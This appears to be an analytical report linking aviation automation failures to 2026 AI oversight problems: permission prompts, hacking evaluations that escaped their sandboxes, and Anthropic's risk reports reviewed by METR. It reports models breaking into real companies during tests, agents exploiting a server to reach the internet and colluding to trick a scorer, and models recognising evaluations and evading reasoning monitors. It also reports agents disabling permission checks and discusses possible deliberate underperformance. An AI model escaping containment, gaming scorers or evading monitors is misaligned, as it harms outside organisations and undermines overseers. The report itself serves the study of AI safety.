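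A similar dispute about Amazon's shopping site followed in March 2026. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) described a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied having this requirement. It said that only one of the incidents under discussion involved AI tools, and attributed that one to a user error whose effects its systems had failed to contain.

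### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight in Article 14, which applies to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, set out, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
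- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Mitchell and colleagues note that the Act also expects overseers to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output or action without adequate checking. Overseers must have these abilities, but that doesn't amount to a general rule that a person must approve every action, so a provider could in principle comply while offering something like auto mode.

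Many coding agents may fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that fixes bugs in an online shop's code probably meets neither condition.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits agents even where it applies. The article depends on a person being able to follow what the system is doing in real time and to halt or undo it, which may be impossible when an agent works very fast or takes an irreversible step. They also found that the Act doesn't clearly oblige companies that use a system to carry out the oversight measures its provider must specify, although it does require them to assign competent, trained people with enough authority.

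In the August study, 86 per cent of the testers approved the dangerous command, even though the prompt seemed to give them the ability to intervene by displaying the command and offering a way to refuse it. A regulator who checks only that this ability exists would miss the problem.

None of these duties is in force yet. In June 2026 the EU's member states gave final approval to a delay, and the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A main reason for the delay was the late arrival of technical standards meant to turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones. European standards bodies were expected to finish them by the end of 2026. Such standards could call for providers to measure how often overseers catch a planted error, which Article 14 does not explicitly require.

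## Testing hacking ability in closed environments: the 2026 incidents

In a closed test environment, nobody needs to approve each action, because whatever the model does should stay inside the environment. AI developers rely on this when they measure how well a model can hack. The usual test is a *capture-the-flag exercise*, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to find hidden information called the flag. Developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the model itself can do.

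In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's test environment had an open internet connection that nobody had noticed. OpenAI had isolated its environment, but its models found a way out.

### From 40 challenges to day-long runs

Anthropic began testing its models' hacking ability in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later added harder tests and hired outside firms to build some of them. By 2026 a single run could take many hours. The runs that led to break-ins involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one model took more than 2,000 actions.

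A model that gives up after a few failed attempts is unlikely to find an open connection, let alone break into a company through it, but one that works for a day has far more chances to do both. Anthropic still depended largely on one layer of defence, the closed environment, and had no process for verifying that it was sealed, as the company admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It had put more work into monitoring the agents its own staff used, and had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

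All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Reviewing a sample was a weak safeguard because the break-ins were rare. Anthropic's first full review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found break-ins in six. A reviewer who reads a random 1 per cent of those runs has about a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of seeing at least one of the six. Reading 10 per cent raises the chance to only 47 per cent, and the reviewer would still have to recognise a real break-in among thousands of pretend ones.

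### Four incidents at Anthropic

| Model | Problem with the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for abandoning the task did not work | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Downloaded the company's user records and, in at least one run, deleted an account | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
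| Claude Mythos 5 | It is unclear whether the exercise had a legitimate solution | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered one security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | The model recognised that the company was real and stopped |

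All four prompts stated, wrongly, that Claude had no internet access. None of them said which systems were in scope.

The models responded differently to signs that they had left the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the 2026 date looked staged. The internal research model ran a long series of checks and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times.

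Some of the problems with the exercises would have mattered little with weaker models. A target that switches off after 24 hours causes no trouble if every model has finished or given up by then. An unsolvable task used to do little more than waste a developer's run.

Anthropic started looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own, and found three the next day. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. The fourth incident, which involved Opus 4.6, dated from January. Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of runs, including this one. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

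The January break-in was a precursor to the others, which began in April. Its transcript recorded a model reaching the open internet from Irregular's environment by the same route that the internal research model later used. Anthropic therefore already had the evidence it needed to close the connection, but nobody had read the transcript.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, so in its view they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was also encouraged that its most recent model had stopped on its own.

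In September, Anthropic still blamed the open connection but also identified two faults in the models. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The second was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

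The best evidence for the change comes from reruns in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package and altered what it saw. When they added signs that the connection was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time in either case. If a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, correcting that belief should have made the model go ahead less often. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and in 22 per cent of those reruns it went looking for a simulated one.

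Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received during the incident, one at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of them to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had judged only about 1 per cent to be real in its written reasoning. The difference is more striking than in the previous comparison but less conclusive, because the fresh copies did not see the earlier context, which included the false assurance that there was no internet access. A person given that assurance would also explain away some of the evidence.

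The reruns also weakened the most encouraging finding from July. When researchers restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. It might have stopped later in some other reruns, but its restraint in the original run was partly luck. But when researchers gave the same model a working way to abandon the task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

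For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than whether the target was real:

| What researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| An instruction from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% |

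A clear rule about scope would therefore probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 break-ins, but such a rule may be less dependable in a long run. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder of the scope came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. These figures come from reruns that began with an attack already under way, so they don't show how well a limit set at the start of the exercise would have worked.

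The September explanation is better supported than the July one, at least for Mythos 5, but it rests on a handful of transcripts, and Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the results. Tools for reading the models' internal states gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic was also investigating itself. It signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to confidential information from staff, but the September findings came before that work.

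### How OpenAI's models got out

Agents in OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection and could fetch software only through an internal server that had outside access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found previously unknown flaws in this server and used it to reach the internet. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and were looking for the answers. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them.

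OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents that cannot get the files they need try to reach the internet through the server. Some start leaving each other messages on it. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an internal team observes both the messages and the forbidden access. |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator control of the server. |
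| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity makes the server fail. Responders discover the takeover, take the server offline and block the flaws they know about. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet through a different flaw. |
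| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. |

The clearest missed opportunity was on 27 June, two weeks before the compromise of Hugging Face. Staff knew that agents in a hacking test were using a shared server in a way nobody had planned. They may have let the run continue because an alert about hacking is easy to discount when it comes from a hacking test. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the server, but it responded by repairing the server, which left the agents with the same tasks and the same reasons to look for a way out. Air France had similarly concentrated on replacing its probes before the loss of Flight 447, while crews' failure to use the airspeed drill went unaddressed.

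OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. An internal team had seen the messages between agents in May, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand the messages' significance. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They repeatedly tried to disguise their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed to want to deceive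 people.

The investigation was narrow. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July, according to METR's account, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well its safeguards and its response worked. The record of missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

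### Tasks that nobody could solve

Anthropic emphasised in July that its models had left the test environment through an existing opening, while OpenAI's had broken through a barrier. This difference is important for security, but in both companies' tests, models left the environment when they could not complete the exercise inside it.

OpenAI's data show this most clearly. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved were 22 per cent of the 898 tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work.

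Training had made this worse. OpenAI found that a model had sometimes been rewarded for getting around a broken task by probing the computer it was running on, and such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model involved. Anthropic had developed training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It now says it was a mistake to leave them out of the final version of Mythos 5, which it did because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy and staff found the version without them more usable. In a later experiment, adding more of this training to an earlier version of the model reduced its average score for biased reasoning from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 10. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

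### Repeating the incidents with other models

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see how its other models would behave. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going out of scope. Another used ordinary software and data tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its closed environment.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the environment in other tasks |
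|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic stresses, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an unusually bad model, and the hacking results don't show steady improvement from one model to the next. The improvement outside hacking is more convincing.

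These percentages probably overstate the risk in ordinary use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever a model did serious harm in the simulated hacking exercise, it had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents were deliberately given open internet access, with some safety filters off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In July 2026, after its security team noticed unusual data transfers, the institute found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations. Willison quotes the institute's count of 19 such instances in 122 attempts, with no known harm. Mythos 5 acted this way in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

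An accidentally open connection cannot explain AISI's result. But the models it tested had not been told to stay off the internet, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported, and the researchers were not sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). METR's (2026) initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

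### New rules for testing

Anthropic paused its hacking tests and changed how it runs them. Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the same practices:

- **Check the environment.** Testers verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, before the real runs start.
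- **Check the task.** Testers confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- **State the limits as instructions.** The prompt should tell the model that it should not access the internet. It should not merely assert that there is no access.
- **Watch the run.** A monitor that knows the permitted scope ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model goes outside it.

The change of wording is small but sensible, because an instruction to stay off the internet still applies if someone misconfigures a machine and leaves the connection open. A statement that there is no internet access would then be false, and may persuade the model that whatever it reaches is simulated.

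OpenAI removed the package server from this research environment. It now runs risky model code in stronger isolation, with two independent sets of network controls, so that one flaw should no longer be enough to breach it. It is also centralising its response to incidents, which addresses the failure to connect the May and June warnings.

### What better isolation would have prevented

A sealed environment would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, as the company concluded. The models used basic techniques and an open connection, so a routine check before each evaluation would have helped more than any improvement in the models' reasoning.

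The OpenAI case is harder because its environment already had a barrier that the company considered adequate. Removing the shared server closes the route the agents used, and a second barrier makes escape less likely. But models that can find unknown flaws may find more, and OpenAI can't prove that none remain. Stopping the test on 27 June, or keeping it stopped after the server failed, would have protected Hugging Face more reliably than another repair.

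Isolation does not change the models' tendency to carry on, which matters because people routinely give agents internet access for ordinary work. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in such work because users are not asking Claude to attack anything and its usual safeguards are on. That is reasonable for hacking, but Mythos 5 tried to leave its environment in 59 per cent of runs in the simulated software and data tasks, where nobody had asked for an attack either.

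Monitoring can cover some of this gap, but it also has weaknesses. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's written reasoning about a simulation misled it. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide an agent's explanations from the classifier in auto mode. But that classifier would have blocked only 7 per cent of the internal research model's actions, possibly because the attack looked like a normal exercise. Anthropic's newer monitors, built to detect escapes, caught the incidents reliably, but the company designed them after it knew what to look for.

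Stricter isolation protects bystanders, but it gives testers less evidence about how a model will behave once it is online. AISI used the open internet to learn what models could do in realistic conditions, but it no longer allows this by default.

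## Judging a model safe from pre-release tests: Anthropic's risk reports

Developers use test results to decide whether to release a model and how far their own staff can rely on it. In its *risk reports*, Anthropic argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It gives three reasons: the models behaved well in tests, they are not capable enough to do catastrophic harm by themselves, and safeguards would probably catch them if they tried. Anthropic renews the argument as its models become more capable.

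Most of the aviation cases involve a disaster, but nobody has traced one to a mistaken risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in every review described here, though its agreement has come to depend heavily on the models' limited capabilities, the reason most certain to weaken.

### The pilot report of October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) summarised Anthropic's first attempt at such an argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The attempt was a rehearsal, because company policy would require a full argument only after a model passed a capability threshold that none had yet reached. They assessed *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, and concluded that for Claude Opus 4 it was very low but not completely negligible.

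METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the three general claims behind the conclusion:

1. Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

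Bowman and colleagues did not think these claims were enough on their own. They also examined nine specific routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of a later model, and the obstacles to each.

Anthropic argued that its conclusion also covered later models within a stated scope. METR agreed, and accepted that Opus 4.1 was within that scope after seeing confidential details of how it differed from Opus 4. Extending a conclusion this way saves work when two models are alike, as the approval of changed aircraft does, but the first claim was short-lived because it would not be true of any model that could work reliably for hours. Anthropic wrote a new report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

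METR's reviewers also found a weakness in the second claim. They had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. A model penalised for this might stop writing them down but still act on them. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

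METR therefore thought that Opus 4 might do some simple misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down. It still considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. So even in 2025, METR was relying on Opus 4's limited capability to make up for doubts about the behaviour tests.

### The February 2026 reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

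That is reasonable evidence, but it comes too late to help decide whether to release a model, and a company that uses a model only internally never gets it.

METR was more critical of a different part of Anthropic's February work, which argued that models automating research and development posed very little risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own evaluations, and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field, suggested that the model was not capable enough.

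### What changed in August 2026

The August report covers models up to 15 July 2026, mainly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organised around eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. In 2025, the first claim was that the model was unreliable at long tasks in general. The new claim is narrower, and probably had to be, because by August nobody could credibly say that Anthropic's best models were unreliable after tens of minutes.

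Anthropic gave several reasons to think serious hidden misalignment was unlikely. It had not seen any in earlier models trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the bad behaviour was easy to spot, though Anthropic became less sure of this argument after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It also expected that a model would need several attempts to do serious harm, and that monitoring would catch at least one of them.

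Most of these reasons depend on the first claim, about covert capabilities, because finding no hidden misalignment is reassuring only if a model would struggle to hide it. Anthropic acknowledged that it might be underestimating its models' ability to hide misalignment, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

The company also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which SiliconANGLE attributed to the recent hacking incidents. According to a security blog's reading of the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating as a precaution. Raising it was sensible, but an argument that supports the same rating before and after such incidents may not be very sensitive to evidence of risk.

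The August report also disclosed failures in the safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people working for outside feedback companies used Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. This failure was quiet because the setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

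In another case, old instructions caused an agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents from the deletion. The company believes the agent that deleted the jobs was trying to delete only its own, but can't confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

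### Evaluation awareness

A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises that a situation is a test. It may then behave differently from how it would in real work. If it behaves well only in tests it recognises, it can pass all of them and still be dangerous.

METR raised this problem in its 2025 review and again in February 2026. It pointed out that a model may find it easy enough to recognise a test without writing out any reasoning, so reading the reasoning would not necessarily reveal it. By August, Anthropic believed its assessment was robust to the problem because it had stress-tested the process, but it also listed the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than it thought. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raised a related doubt about companies' alignment benchmarks, that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model behave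 better or has only taught it to do well on the benchmark.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. The *system card*, a document of test results that OpenAI publishes with a model, also recorded more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quoted these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra.

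Evaluation awareness can make a model look either more or less safe than it is. In the 2026 hacking incidents, some Claude models did real harm while treating real systems as part of an exercise. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may behave worse in a test than it would in real use, so testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is less safe than its results suggest.

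### METR's best guess in October 2026

In October, METR reviewed the August argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk had been low in July. But they called this their best guess and based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities. They found Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training much less persuasive.

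They judged the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The second criticism is more serious because, if a dangerous model would probably have received the same rating, the rating is weak evidence that this one is safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore tend to trust the safeguards too much.

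The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers with more access might have found the safeguards stronger or weaker.

Anthropic can fairly reply that it was assessing the risk in July, and that a model's inability to do serious harm is a good reason to call the risk low. It may be the best reason, since testers can watch a model fail at a task but can't directly observe its goals. However, a model might fail on purpose. In 2025 Anthropic thought a misaligned model would usually gain little by doing so, because people would then give it less access and responsibility. METR disagreed, because such a model might want to hide its abilities until a better opportunity came.

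### Why the same results become weaker evidence

Suppose two models, one released a year after the other, both pass every behaviour test. Before testing, the developer thinks each has a 20 per cent chance of some harmful tendency. A model without the tendency always passes, and a model with it passes with probability *p*. After a pass, the chance that the model has the tendency is 0.2*p* ÷ (0.2*p* + 0.8). All the inputs below are invented:

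| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harmful model passes (*p*) | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that the model is harmful, given a pass | 2.4% | 16.7% |
| Chance that a harmful model could cause a catastrophe | 1% | 20% |
| Overall risk | 0.024% | 3.3% |

The later model has the same test results as the earlier one, but its risk is about 137 times as high because it is more capable and better at recognising tests. The increase in capability alone would have raised the risk twentyfold.

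The real figures are unknown, but capability is clearly rising fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. By November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

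Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.2 between reports. They would have nearly doubled between 15 July, the last date the August report covers, and METR's review on 20 October.

A long time horizon does not by itself make a model dangerous. The tasks are mostly software problems, and completing them half the time is very different from reliably carrying out sabotage without anyone noticing. In 2025 METR thought that even reliable work on hour-long tasks would be far below what sabotage required. But it did not say what level of ability would be enough, so it is hard to know how much margin is left.

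Capability is also becoming harder to measure. In 2025, METR advised Anthropic to find ways to establish an upper bound on a model's ability to do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. By August 2026, according to the security blog, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated: models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

In the August report, Anthropic also said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress, the point at which it thought self-improving AI might become a concern. It was less confident than before that this point had not been reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

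### Evaluators inside the company

METR had more information for that second review because Anthropic was giving outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish some of its evidence because it could help criminals or competitors. Outside evaluators could see that evidence and publish their conclusions.

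Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

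This improves on the terms of the October misalignment review, under which Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether. The comparison with bank examiners is a little generous, though, because examiners have a regulator's legal powers and METR, a nonprofit, does not.

METR's November work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows both the value and the limits of closer access. The evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on questions where experts with the same evidence might disagree.

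Cotra thinks people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need the right expertise as well as access, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She also warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

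In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried to make comparison easier by assessing the misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same period.

Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. Funding matters because, by Anthropic's own standard, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it assesses.

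## Warning signs the cases share, and where cockpits and AI differ

In each of these nine cases, people kept relying on a procedure whose assumptions no longer fully held.

| Case | Procedure | Broken assumption | Unchecked failure | Earliest available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, 1992 | Instrument scan and mode callouts | A wrong setting looks wrong | A descent far too steep | An objection to the display during certification |
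| San Francisco, 2013 | Airspeed monitoring | Pilots know whether the autothrottle is protecting the speed | Loss of speed in HOLD | A test pilot's objection during Boeing 787 flight tests |
| Nagoya, 1994 | Overpowering the autopilot by hand | A hard push gives the pilot sole control of pitch | A tailplane moving against the pilot | An A300-600 incident in March 1985 |
| Flight 447, 2009 | Pilot takeover, with airspeed and stall drills | A surprised crew can steady the aircraft and diagnose the fault | A climb into a stall | An A330 incident in November 2003 |
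| Two-pilot crews, 1981 | Certification by workload | A crew with time to spare is safe | Errors caused by cockpit design | Errors logged on the DC-9-80's test flights |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Runaway-stabilizer drill | Pilots recognise the fault and respond in about four seconds | Repeated nose-down movement | A slow response in a 2012 simulator session |
| Coding agents, 2026 | Permission prompts | Users read each request | Approval of dangerous commands | A 93% acceptance rate that Anthropic published in March 2026 |
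| Hacking tests, 2026 | Closed test environment | Models cannot reach real systems | Break-ins at outside organisations | Anthropic: a January transcript. OpenAI: escape attempts in May |
| Risk reports, 2025–26 | Judging a model from pre-release tests | A harmful model would probably fail them | None known, but possibly hidden misalignment | METR's doubts in 2025 about the model's written reasoning |

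### Testing the candidate signs

Seven features of these cases could plausibly serve as warnings elsewhere. The next table shows which cases had each one before the harm, or before the decision if no harm followed. Some of the "partly" entries are debatable.

| Candidate sign | Clearly present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human response is credited but not measured | Strasbourg, Nagoya, Flight 447, 737 MAX, coding agents | San Francisco, two-pilot crews, risk reports | Hacking tests |
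| Near-universal approval is taken as review | Coding agents | None | The other eight |
| Precursors are treated as individual mistakes | Strasbourg, Nagoya | Flight 447, two-pilot crews, 737 MAX, hacking tests | San Francisco, coding agents, risk reports |
| Few accidents stand in for a working safeguard | Flight 447, two-pilot crews | Nagoya, 737 MAX, hacking tests, risk reports | Strasbourg, San Francisco, coding agents |
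| Changes are assessed singly | 737 MAX | Nagoya, two-pilot crews | The other six |
| The safeguard was last tested on a weaker system | 737 MAX | Flight 447, hacking tests, risk reports | The other five |
| The supervisor depends on what the supervised system reports | Flight 447, 737 MAX, hacking tests, risk reports | Strasbourg, coding agents | San Francisco, Nagoya, two-pilot crews |

The number of warning signs does not distinguish the disasters from the success. Two-pilot crews, the success, show four of the signs at least partly, as many as Nagoya and more than Strasbourg. San Francisco shows only one, and only partly, although it had one of the clearest warnings. The signs are therefore better used as reasons to run a test than as predictions. For a case like San Francisco, the useful precaution is to keep a list of objections that test staff raise and record what anyone did about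 them.

### Human responses that nobody measured

The most common warning sign was that designers or managers relied on a human response they had not measured. In the hacking tests, the main safeguard was a barrier rather than a person, but Anthropic had not checked that either. For two-pilot crews, the sign would have been partly a false alarm, because two pilots turned out to be enough even though Douglas had measured how busy they were and not how reliably they caught errors.

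Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, aviation oversight still has gaps. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report that in 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

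The most direct check is to plant known faults and count how many people catch. Gan and Gan would use new cases with independently confirmed answers. They would also score false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise look perfect. They combine the two in a standard measure of how well someone can tell a faulty case from a sound one:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

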